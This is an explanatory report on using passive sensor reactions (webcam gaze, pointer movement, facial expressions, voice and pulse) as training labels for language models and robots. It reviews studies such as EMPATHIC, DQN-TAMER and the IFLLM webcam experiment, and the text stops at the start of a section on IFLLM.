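# Passive implicit feedback from device sensors as a source of training labels

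## What passive implicit feedback is

Passive implicit feedback is a person's reaction to a machine's behaviour, recorded by a sensor but not intended as a rating. It may be a frown, a sigh, a second look at a paragraph or a mouse pointer that stops moving. Developers of AI systems are interested in such reactions as training data. The usual alternative is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement such as pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing the better of two answers, but most people do not bother to give it.

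For example, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, built a website where paid crowd workers asked two language models questions and read the answers side by side in front of a webcam. After a short calibration to fit eye-tracking software to the reader's face and screen, the website recorded the positions of the gaze and mouse pointer, and the character of text under each, about ten times a second. It stored no video. Software then reduced these records to a few dozen quantities, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest character reached. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, used these quantities to predict which answer the reader preferred. This prediction became the label for the pair of answers, and Chang and colleagues used the labelled pairs to train eight small language models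 to write more like the preferred answers.

The random forest was trained to recognise how people read an answer they like, using data from readers who also stated their preference explicitly. Passive recording therefore still needs explicit judgements. At best it reduces how many are needed, if a classifier fitted to a few people who rate answers also works for the many who don't.

### How a reaction trains a model

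A label is the target value attached to a training example. Here it is usually "good" or "bad" for a single answer, or "first answer better" for two answers to the same request. The two answers and their label make up a preference pair.

A reward is a number that measures how good a learning system's behaviour was. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to do or say. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a request x. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

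A language model in training produces far more answers than people could ever read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an output, and let its predictions stand in for the people. A common version gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

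Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training sets the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the process. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and human raters choose the better one. An algorithm learns from their choices to predict how a human would rate other responses, and developers use the resulting reward model to fine-tune the language model. This last step can be simple. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta had their model write four candidate answers to each prompt, picked one by its reward score and updated the model on that answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the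 original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, give its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in this form for a single pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the other one, π the model in training, π₀ a frozen reference model, and β a constant that scales the comparison. If π starts as a copy of π₀, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as π makes y⁺ more likely, and y⁻ less likely, than π₀ does. The formula includes no check on the label, so a reversed label pushes π towards the worse answer.

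DPO needs pairs of answers, and a frown at a single answer doesn't provide one. Wang and colleagues create a pair by keeping the answer that displeased the user as y⁻ and having the current model write a new one as y⁺, assuming that the new answer is usually better. Another training method, KTO, accepts single answers marked good or bad, which is why Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) chose it in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*.

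Chang and colleagues call the random forest in the webcam study a reward model, but it differs from an ordinary reward model, which scores text. The random forest is a reaction mapping, a learned function that estimates the reward from sensor data about a person. It can score only answers that somebody has already read while a sensor was running, so every new round of training needs new readers, which Chang and colleagues list as a limitation. A developer could avoid this by training an ordinary reward model on the labels that the reaction mapping produces, but this would add a second layer of estimation.

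### Three conditions

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a robotics paper, states the problem formally. A person has a private reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to that person. The machine never observes R. It receives only observations x, such as video frames of a face, and the probability of each x depends on R and on what the machine did. To earn as much as possible under R, the machine has to infer R from x. Cui and colleagues add that much else in the room and in the person also affects x, which causes most of the difficulty.

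One definition of implicit feedback includes any evaluative signal that people give off naturally and don't intend as explicit communication, from facial expressions to tone of voice. This report adds a requirement about the device, so its definition has three conditions.

- The reaction is evaluative. It carries information about how good or bad the machine's behaviour was in the person's eyes. This is weaker than it sounds, since a noisy hint is enough, but it does rule out reactions to something else, like a smile at a text message.
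- The person does not mean it as a rating. What counts is intention, and a person may know perfectly well that the camera is on.
- An ordinary device records it, in the background, without the person having to submit anything.

The intention condition matches how Microsoft and Google distinguish explicit from implicit feedback in their design advice. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* describes explicit feedback as what the user intentionally provides to improve the system, and implicit feedback as what the system gathers from the user's actions. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* likewise reserves "explicit" for deliberate commentary. Both use "implicit" very broadly, so the device condition is useful for narrowing the term.

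The following devices are the obvious candidates. The last column is there because every one of these signals has an innocent explanation.

| Sensor | What it records | What it might indicate | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Facial movement, head pose, direction of gaze | Approval, confusion, attention | A joke from someone else in the room |
| Microphone | Sighs, laughter, muttering, tone of voice | Annoyance, amusement, relief | A phone call |
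| Pointer and touch screen | Position, speed, pauses, scrolling | Interest, rereading, skipping | A text too long for the window |
| Keyboard | Typing rhythm, pauses, deletions | Hesitation or irritation after an answer | A slow typist |
| Motion sensor in a phone or watch | Jolts, tilting, putting the device down | Surprise, loss of interest | Getting off a bus |
| Pulse sensor in a watch or ring | Heart rate and its variation | Stress, excitement | Coffee or a flight of stairs |

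Sensors differ in what they can detect, even in principle. Facial expressions can show whether a person is pleased or displeased, although Cui and colleagues point out that a smile may express frustration as well as satisfaction. A pulse sensor can detect at most that the wearer reacted to something, not whether they liked it.

### What it is not

**Clicks and purchases.** Search engines and online shops have trained on their users' behaviour for decades, and the phrase "implicit feedback" became common in the literature on them. In the 1990s, researchers working on news filters tried using the time a reader spent on an article as a substitute for a rating. Douglas Oard and Jinmook Kim wrote about implicit feedback for recommender systems in 1998, and in 2002 Thorsten Joachims trained search rankings on click logs. He anticipated the preference pair by treating a user who skips the first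 result and clicks the third as preferring the third. Reading time fits the definition above and is a direct precursor of gaze and pointer records. Clicks and purchases fall outside the definition because they are commands that the user sends to get something. Chang and colleagues observe that chatbots give their users very little to click on, so they turn to mouse and gaze data instead.

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing a task so that a machine can copy it. It shows the machine what to do, whereas a person's reaction shows only how well the machine did. The same sensor can collect both. A log of mouse movements, for example, might be either, depending on whether the person was doing the task or watching a machine do it.

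Emotion recognition uses much the same signals as a reaction mapping, but it estimates the person's state, as in a program that flags angry callers to a supervisor. A reaction mapping estimates how good the machine's behaviour is, and that estimate is used in training. Cui and colleagues map facial movements straight to reward values without naming an emotion.

**Corrections typed into a chat.** These need a longer treatment, since many papers about "implicit feedback" for language models are really about them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, a later version of the paper that used KTO, read through the first 300 multi-turn conversations in a public collection of chats. After they removed offensive conversations and those in other languages, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback on the model's previous answer.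 They sorted the 101 instances into five types:

- repeating or rephrasing the request (37)
- asking for clarification (24)
- pointing out an error and how to fix it (18)
- pointing out an error and leaving it there (13)
- praise or thanks (9)

They call this feedback explicit, because the user refers openly to the answer or asks again. Wang and colleagues call the same kind of feedback implicit. Under the definition used here, it is not passive in either case, because the user writes a message and sends it to the system. Rephrasing comes closest to being passive, since the user tries again without judging the answer, but it is still a message to the system.

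Typed feedback is plentiful but hard to extract. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the same conversations for it. The model flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 that a human had found, though the researchers consider many of the false alarms debatable. On the full collection of a million chats, the method yielded about 174,000 examples, with about fifteen complaints for every example of praise. Most of the gain from training on the praise seems to have come from exposure to chats of any kind. In the earlier version of the paper, a model trained on the extracted praise beat the same model without that training in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats won 75%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which studied two such collections, calls this feedback "noisy as a learning signal"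 in its full title.

### Hard cases

When a person knows that smiles train the agent, their smile can be either explicit or passive feedback. A smile meant for the agent's benefit is a rating, so it counts as explicit, while an involuntary smile is passive. The camera records the same movement either way, so the classification depends on the person's state of mind and can't be determined from the data. Several early experiments on learning from faces directly asked participants to teach with their expressions. Cui and colleagues instead told participants only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes", which is probably as close to a clean case of passive feedback as an experiment with informed consent can get.

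Sudden braking by a driver while an assistance system is steering is harder to classify. The braking is a command to the car, so it resembles a demonstration of what the system should have done. But how hard and how late the driver brakes carries information beyond the command. A gentle press and a stamp both stop the car, but only the stamp suggests that the driver was frightened. It seems reasonable to count the force and timing as passive feedback and the decision to brake as a correction. Even then, the first condition may fail if the driver braked for a child no system could have anticipated.

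A laboratory headset that picks up brain signals easily meets the first two conditions, perhaps better than a webcam does, and some researchers do call such signals "implicit feedback". It fails the third condition, which is a practical one, because millions of people at home will not supply data that require a technician and a special device. Chang and colleagues used webcams instead of proper eye trackers for the same reason, and accepted the loss of precision. If people started wearing such headsets every day, the classification would have to change.

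Any browser can record scrolling, and hardly anyone means it as a rating, but it is not clearly an evaluation. People scroll because the text continues below the edge of the window, and a reader who scrolls to the end may be absorbed or may be hunting for the one useful sentence. Scrolling counts as passive implicit feedback to the extent that it predicts the judgement the reader would have given if asked. This has to be tested, and the answer may differ between long answers on a small screen, where scrolling may be predictive, and short ones, where it may not.

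Han and colleagues trained on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply, and describe it as an implicit signal. The heart may express affection more than a judgment of quality, but it counts as explicit here because users give it on purpose to a particular reply, by pressing and holding the message and then selecting the heart.

### How rare explicit ratings are

The case for collecting passive reactions depends on explicit ones being scarce, but the figure cited for that scarcity has weaker support than it appears to. Chang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and cite Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues didn't report a measurement of their own, but cited a May 2024 guide on the blog of Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect user feedback on their language-model products and so has an interest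 in the answer. Nebuly's own figure also varies. The announcement of a talk by one of its employees, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), gives it as less than 1%.

Logs give better numbers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. About 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These turns came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. At Meta, Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, though that is only one of the available reactions.

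These are shares of messages and conversations, whereas the popular 1–3% figure is a share of users. The 120 rated conversations at Google could have come from a few enthusiasts or from as many as 120 of the 372 developers, nearly a third, so the logs neither confirm nor refute that figure. They do show that a typical answer gets no rating, which matters more for training. Surveys are little help with the rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu questioned 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, but they had aimed to recruit people who had already submitted feedback.

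Typed feedback fills some of the gap, but most of it is negative. Nam and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment analysis on the developers' messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share with a thumb rating. About seven in eight of these turns were negative. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-4 labelled 12% of conversations as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages, because people who have what they wanted often just leave. Users also have more reason to complain than to say thanks, since a complaint may get them a better answer.

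Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied with the product. Sensors can collect feedback without asking for it. A pointer log of those nine weeks at Google would have held some trace of nearly every answer a developer read on screen, including those that satisfied the developer and ended the conversation. However, there would have been only about 200 ratings to help interpret all those traces.

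## Inferring a reward from faces, voices and pulse

A frown is a useful training label only if people frown more often at bad behaviour than at good. Cui and colleagues make this dependence explicit in a formal problem they call learning from implicit human feedback.

They begin with the Markov decision process, the usual way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a reward function R. They then replace R with the person's private reward function, Rᴴ, and add an observation function Ξ for the recorded reactions x:

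Ξ(x | trajectory, Rᴴ)

This is the probability that the sensor records x, given the machine's states and actions so far (its trajectory) and the person's reward function. The setup resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, except that the uncertainty is about what the person wants rather than which state the machine is in.

The machine doesn't start out with Ξ either, so a developer has to estimate it from data or make assumptions about it. Ξ may also change. Cui and colleagues treat Rᴴ as fixed but allow reactions to change as the person forms new expectations of the machine, so a mistake that makes someone gasp on the first day may get no reaction by the tenth. It is also hard to match a reaction to its cause, because people may wince before a crash or a few seconds after it, by which time the machine has done several other things.

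### What a smile is worth

Suppose a household robot puts a bowl in a cupboard, and it is equally likely that the owner approves or disapproves. Suppose also that people smile after 30% of good events and 15% of bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a smile:

odds after = odds before × P(smile | good) / P(smile | bad) = 1 × 0.30 / 0.15 = 2

One smile moves even odds to 2 to 1, a 67% probability that the owner approves. If the robot puts the bowl there three times and gets a smile each time, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, provided the smiles are independent. One long smile that the camera logs three times is a single piece of evidence, and so are three smiles from an owner who is in a good mood all day.

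The absence of a smile is much weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds of approval by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, which lowers the probability from 50% to 45%. The robot would usually get only this weak evidence, because even good events produce no smile 70% of the time.

Suppose that people also smile in frustration, after a further 15% of bad events. Both rates are then 30%, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay even after any number of smiles. A robot that still used the old ratio would wrongly reach odds of 8 to 1 after three smiles, and those odds would double with each further smile.

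Cui and colleagues' recordings came close to this case. Two of the researchers marked the observers' gestures by hand without seeing what the observers were watching. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with good or bad events, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Frowning eyebrows were associated with bad events and nods with good ones, most often starting about a second and a half after the event. There is a long-running dispute about what expressions mean and whether they mean the same thing in everyone. It belongs in the discussion of systematic errors, but a developer can avoid part of it by estimating from data how often each expression follows good or bad events.

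### How EMPATHIC works

EMPATHIC, the framework in the same paper, first estimates how reactions relate to rewards, using a task whose rewards the researchers know. It then applies that estimate to people whose reactions are the only source of information.

The first stage needs recordings of people who care about a known reward, so the researchers tied the reward to money. Each of 17 participants received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a "Robotaxi" for each of three sessions. The taxi, a yellow bus on an 8-by-8 grid, earned $6 for each passenger it picked up and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. After each session the researchers added or removed chips accordingly, and participants exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end. Participants also chose their vehicle, which affected only its appearance but may have made them care more. The researchers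 had programmed the taxi to drive badly. After each pickup or collision, it chose at random which of the three kinds of object to pursue as if it were worth $6, which gave participants many events to react to.

Software called OpenFace then estimated the position of the head and the strength of a set of facial action units in each frame of the video, which ran at 30 frames per second. Action units are standard codes for single facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, converted changes in head position into features that can distinguish a nod or a shake from a slow turn. The system merged consecutive frames and kept the highest value of each feature, to cover more time with fewer numbers.

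The hand-marked gestures suggested that reactions tend to fall between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. An automatic search of windows within this range found that the best one started at the event and ended twelve merged frames later. The final system therefore does not use people's anticipation, and it can evaluate an event only after a delay.

A small neural network took the features from this window and gave a probability to each of the three rewards: +6, −1 and −5. For a single event, the loss it minimised amounts to

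loss = −log p(correct reward) − λ₁ log p(correct sign) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

The second term penalises confusing a gain with a loss more than confusing a small loss with a large one. In the third term, a is the record of hand-marked gestures and o is the network's prediction of them. Training the network to recognise gestures helps it learn useful features from very little data. The search selected λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1. The network's input includes neither the map nor the bus's actions, so the same network can be tried on a different task.

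In the second stage, the system has to work out which object carries which reward. Three objects and three rewards allow six rankings, and each starts with a probability of one sixth. After each event the system updates the probability of every ranking m:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here q is the event and x is the reaction to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bus hits a parked car and the network, given only the observer's face, gives a 50% probability to −5, 30% to −1 and 20% to +6. Two of the six rankings assign −5 to parked cars, and the probability of each rises from 17% to 25%. The two that assign −1 fall to 15% each, and the two that assign +6 fall to 10% each. The bus then drives in the way that would be best if the most probable ranking were true, and the probabilities are updated again after the next event.

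### What the tests found

Before training the network, Cui and colleagues tried the task themselves. Six of them watched a clip of each participant's face next to the game, with coloured masks hiding which objects were which, and ranked the three objects by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal and 0 on average for guesses. Their mean score was 0.209, which means they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the six reached 0.569, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one significantly better than chance. Another scored below zero. The faces evidently held some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers could infer little from them.

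The network trained on sessions with 17 participants, then did better than chance on one session from each that the researchers had kept out of training (p = 0.0024). Without the hand-marked gestures, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this good by pure guessing, so a low one is evidence that an effect exists, not that it is large.

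A live test used ten new observers. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in their own homes. The observers were not paid and did not get the practice drive that the first group had. The bus earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions, and significantly more in eight. In seven sessions, the system ended up giving the highest probability to a ranking that leads to the best driving, but it settled firmly on such a ranking in only three.

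For the last test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only aluminium cans into a recycling bin. The researchers dropped the three-way part of the loss, used the network's output as a score for how positive a face looked, and averaged the score over each recording and then across viewers. The resulting ranking of eight robot movements had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034).

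These tests are fairly convincing evidence that a signal exists in people who watch closely and have something at stake, but the samples are too small to show how reliable it is. At 95% confidence, nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven out of ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. The correlation of 0.70 is based on eight movements and the pooled faces of 14 people, so it is weak evidence of what a robot could learn from one owner. The participants in the main study were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20.

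The conditions also favoured the system. Participants sat in an isolated room and only had to watch, and in the driving game the program had the exact times when the bus hit something. When Cui and colleagues tried to train networks to judge every action, for example by how much worse it was than the best one available, the networks fitted their training data but failed on new data. A robot in a kitchen would face this harder problem, because it would have no record of which moments mattered.

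### Earlier attempts

Cui and colleagues believed that theirs was the first system to learn from people who had not been instructed to teach or react. The user in *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) did have such instructions. A simulated gripper had to choose the right grip for each object, and a single, well-trained user pressed a button whenever it chose wrongly. The researchers also asked the user to show pleasure or displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions. From the positions of 23 points on the eyebrows and mouth, the program learned to predict future reward, which depended on how likely the user was to press the button.

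With a new object in every round, this user pressed the button 137.4 times on average over 15 rounds with the face-reading program, and 623.6 times with a program that had no view of the face. The comparison program received only an identity number for each object, though, so it could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. With just two grips and few objects, it did better than the face-reading program. Veeriah and colleagues report that the face-reading program learned to keep switching grips until the user made an approving face. The face therefore served as a second button, which makes the expressions explicit feedback in the terms of this report. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a much larger study, also used explicit feedback, since its participants knew that their expressions would be used for teaching.

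Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, worked on what happens when feedback is late, patchy and sometimes wrong. TAMER is an older method in which a program learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action with the best prediction. Their version adds a second prediction, Q, of the task's own long-term reward, and picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q + α_h H

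where H is the predicted feedback. The weight α_h shrinks over time, so that human feedback guides early exploration and the task's reward takes over later. Most of the evidence comes from simulated observers, which are programs that send +1 when the learner moves closer to its goal and −1 when it doesn't. A delay of up to two steps was enough to cancel the benefit of simply adding such feedback to the reward, while the combined method still learned quickly.

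Arakawa and colleagues used real faces only in a demonstration with a toy car in a maze. An expression classifier turned "happy" into +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness into −1. Its flip rate, the probability that a two-way label is the wrong way round, was about 0.15. They say that the car learned well anyway, and offer a video as evidence. If such errors are random, enough labels can average them out.

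Two other projects from 2018 come closer to passive feedback. Both trained a model to predict people's reactions from the output alone, so they did not need a person in front of the sensor at every round of training.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a sketch of something, such as a cat. They showed 334 sketches to 28 people through a website while a webcam recorded their faces and software measured their expressions. One network learned to predict the expressions from the 128 numbers. Another learned to alter the numbers to raise the predicted amusement and contentment and lower the predicted sadness and concentration. They chose these four based on a pilot with seven people, in which ratings of the sketches correlated with contentment (0.58), amusement (0.55), concentration (−0.58) and sadness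 (−0.41).

In a blind comparison, 79 users preferred the retrained program's sketch 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times (about 62% to 38%). This is probably the best early evidence for the approach, because the final judgments came from people stating a preference, not from another expression detector. The signal was still poor, because viewers smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and they looked sadder as they saw more sketches. A smile at one's own face is unrelated to the sketch, so it adds noise without favouring one kind of drawing, which may be why so little data was enough.

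McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse. When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the skin to the muscles, and the pulse wave at the fingertip shrinks. Four people with sensors on their fingers each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. In one recording the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall, so the signal gave some warning of the crash. A network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave from the view through the windscreen, and its prediction became part of the reward for a computer-driven car:

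total reward = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the ordinary reward, such as speed, and r̃ is the predicted pulse wave, which is high when a human driver would be calm. With λ around 0.25, the car learned faster than without the pulse reward and drove for longer before crashing. At very low λ it hardly moved, because a human driver would be calm in a stationary car.

It is less clear how well the network predicted the pulse. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error for the first driver was 0.189, and the error from random guessing was 0.150 higher. If the random guesses were spread evenly over the scale, a constant guess of 0.5 would have had an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The published driving results use this driver's network, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks. The predicted pulse still worked better as a reward than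 a formula based on the exact distance to the nearest wall, so the network had apparently learned something useful about driving, even if it predicted the pulse poorly.

There are two reasons not to read this as feedback on a machine. The drivers were reacting to their own driving, so their pulses didn't reflect a judgement of anyone else's. The method also treats all arousal as bad, which is reasonable in a maze full of walls but would be wrong for someone enjoying a computer game.

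### Robots that notice their mistakes

Recent work on robots mostly tries only to tell from people's reactions whether the robot has just made a mistake, rather than to learn a reward. Detecting a mistake is enough for the robot to stop and ask.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) tested such a system live, whereas most earlier studies had analysed recordings afterwards. Software looked for signs of a reaction to an error in the person's facial action units. If it found them in more than half of the last four seconds, and the robot arm was moving or had moved within the past three seconds, the robot paused and asked a neutral question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" A spoken reaction like "you missed it" could also trigger the question. If the person answered that all was well, the face detector temporarily became less sensitive.

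Fourteen people worked with this robot, and another fourteen worked with one that waited for them to report its errors. In a bench-building task, the robot with the detector registered errors after 9.0 seconds on average, and the other after 11.2 seconds. Reactions triggered 38.5% of the first robot's detections, and people reported the other errors themselves. In a packing task, which the face detector had not been trained on, reactions triggered 53.8% of detections, and the delays were 4.8 seconds with the detector and 6.7 seconds without it.

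Not all of this gain came from reading faces. In the packing task, the robot detected errors no faster from people's reactions than from their spoken reports. People reported errors sooner to a robot that asked questions than to one that didn't.

Asking first also makes false alarms less harmful, because participants tended to take unnecessary questions as a sign of attention. Stiber and colleagues report how many errors the system caught, but not how often it asked unnecessarily. False alarms would do more harm in training data, where nobody checks the wrong labels. Each question also pairs a reaction with the person's own account of it, which is the kind of data needed for a reaction mapping. The system used the answers only to adjust its sensitivity, and Stiber and colleagues suggest learning from them as a next step.

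It is less certain whether a detector works on people outside its training data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that models could recognise repeated errors across different interactions with the same person, but did not test them on new people. In *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues used two infrared cameras on a neckband to record faces from below while people watched short videos of humans failing, robots failing or nothing going wrong. With usable data from 25 of 30 participants, they report that their detector outperformed both webcam video and OpenFace features, and generalised especially well to new data from the same person. The neckband isn't an ordinary device, and large earrings spoiled two of the recordings. The detector also learned to recognise any failure, by a person or a robot, so if someone laughed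 at a robot falling over while playing football, the label would be the same as for a look of alarm.

Researchers also disagree about who should decide what counts as an error. In many studies the experimenter plants the mistakes and labels them. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), a study of facial reactions to four types of failure in conversation, collected the labels from the users instead. The user's judgment matters for rewards because a lapse that didn't bother the user shouldn't count as a bad outcome. Stiber and colleagues also allowed for differences in judgment by including a seven-second pause that some participants might not see as an error. The newest shared benchmark, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), adds the task of anticipating an error before it has fully happened.

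The situation matters as much as the face when interpreting a player's reaction, as an example in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) shows. Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, describes an online study in which people played a version of Space Invaders with a robot partner. Their faces, gaze and head position predicted "decently well" which partner behaviour they preferred. But one player's confused and upset look, which seemed like clear criticism of the robot, came just after she lost her first life and her spaceship disappeared. The robot had nothing to do with it. Candon concluded that relying on implicit feedback alone was too hard, and now combines it with a button for "good job" or "bad job", although players who concentrate on a game seldom press it.

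Some later research, like EMPATHIC, learns a whole task from people's reactions, but it uses brain signals, which fall outside the definition used here. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded neural responses to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did clearly better than with a sparse reward and about as well as with a dense one, which gives frequent guidance but takes work to design.

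### Voice

Researchers have paid less attention to the voice than to the face as a source of rewards. In 2018, Jaques and colleagues imagined a home assistant that would detect an angry or frustrated tone and learn not to repeat whatever caused it. A microphone suits this purpose well because a voice assistant has to listen anyway. But Stiber and colleagues built a system that converts speech to text before a language model interprets it, so the system can use the words "you missed it" but not the sigh that comes with them. Candon told AIhub that tone can even reverse the meaning of the words, as in a sarcastic "good job robot".

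*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) provides data for testing this. The dataset has features of speech, face and head position from 16 hours of conversation between people and two machines that run on language models, a social robot and a smart speaker, and it labels the machines' errors. A model that detects errors from tone would still not be enough to provide a reward, because most answers are neither errors nor especially good.

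Hume AI, a voice company that the psychologist Alan Cowen founded in 2021, makes stronger claims. According to Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, a company profile from an investment firm, it trains its models with "reinforcement learning from human expression", which adjusts their output towards the qualities that people prefer in a human voice. In the company's own account of its training, *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, the reward comes from a large collection of audio that human raters have labelled. The account doesn't use the name "reinforcement learning from human expression", which suggests that users' sighs and laughter serve as rewards. The raters' labels are explicit judgements, even when the recordings contain spontaneous emotion.

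Hume AI sensibly argues that emotional quality and task success need separate scores. Otherwise, a voice agent could make up for an unfinished booking by sounding warm, or for upsetting a caller by finishing the booking quickly. The same risk showed up on a small scale in the simulated car, which hardly moved when its reward came mostly from the predicted pulse.

There is very little public evidence for the method itself. The company's article contains no results, and Contrary Research's profile covers the technique in one sentence. The profile also mentions more than 40 published articles and favourable internal benchmarks against a competitor, but the articles mainly support the company's theory of emotional expression, and the benchmarks compare finished products. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the same voice model with and without this training, which would be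 needed to show that the expression reward makes a difference.

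## Predicting preferences from gaze and pointer movement

Readers have to look at an answer to read it, and often have to scroll, even if their faces show nothing. Chang and colleagues built a dataset from such movements called IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), which is probably the most direct evidence so far that ordinary devices can supply labels for training a chatbot.

### How a webcam estimates gaze

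Chang and colleagues tracked gaze with WebGazer, software that runs inside a web browser. Programs of this kind find the face in each video frame and cut out small images of the eyes. When a person looks to one side, the dark iris moves across the white of the eye, which changes the pattern of light and dark pixels. A regression model, an equation fitted to examples, converts this pattern into a position on the screen. In a simple version, the horizontal position is a weighted sum of the brightness of the pixels:

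x = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ + b

Here p₁ to pₙ are the brightness values, and the program has to learn the weights w and the constant b. A second equation gives the vertical position.

The examples come from calibration, in which the person looks at a series of points at known positions, usually while clicking on them. Each click pairs an image of the eyes with a correct position, and the program chooses weights that keep the squared errors at these points small. It usually also penalises large weights, because there may be more pixels than clicks, and an unrestricted equation could then fit every calibration point perfectly and still be badly wrong elsewhere on the screen.

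The fitted weights suit one face, one camera and one posture. If the person leans back or the light changes, the estimates get worse. WebGazer therefore shows users their own picture and asks them to keep their head inside a green box. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues had workers recalibrate in every session. They also required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%, but do not explain how this percentage relates to distance on the screen.

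In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used a dedicated laboratory eye tracker with an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 mm at their viewing distance of 60 cm. Webcam estimates are often several degrees off, and an error of 4 degrees at the same distance would be about 4 cm, or several lines of text. Chang and colleagues used large type and wide line spacing to reduce this problem.

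Unlike gaze, pointer position doesn't have to be estimated, because the browser reports it exactly. But the pointer may not be where the person is reading. In IFLLM, pointer and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, because readers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll, but only weakly correlated for short ones.

### From traces to features

Suppose an answer is 1,200 characters long, and the reader's gaze falls on it in 240 records. At ten records per second, the reading time is 24 seconds. If the gaze got as far as the 900th character, the reader got through 75% of the answer. If the reader spent 12 seconds on the other answer, the difference in reading time is 12 seconds and the ratio is 2. The pointer trace gives the same measures.

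Chang and colleagues also divided the records into 20 equal periods and calculated the average position in the text for each, which helps distinguish a steady reader from one who skips to the end and comes back. Gaze estimates jump around, so whenever a gaze point fell inside an answer, they assumed the person kept looking at that answer for the next second.

Many of the features come in two versions. The "total" version uses every record, while the "reviewing" version leaves out the periods when the software estimates that the person was rating the answers or typing the next question. The exclusion matters because a classifier could otherwise predict the rating from the movements people make while giving it.

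### The IFLLM experiment

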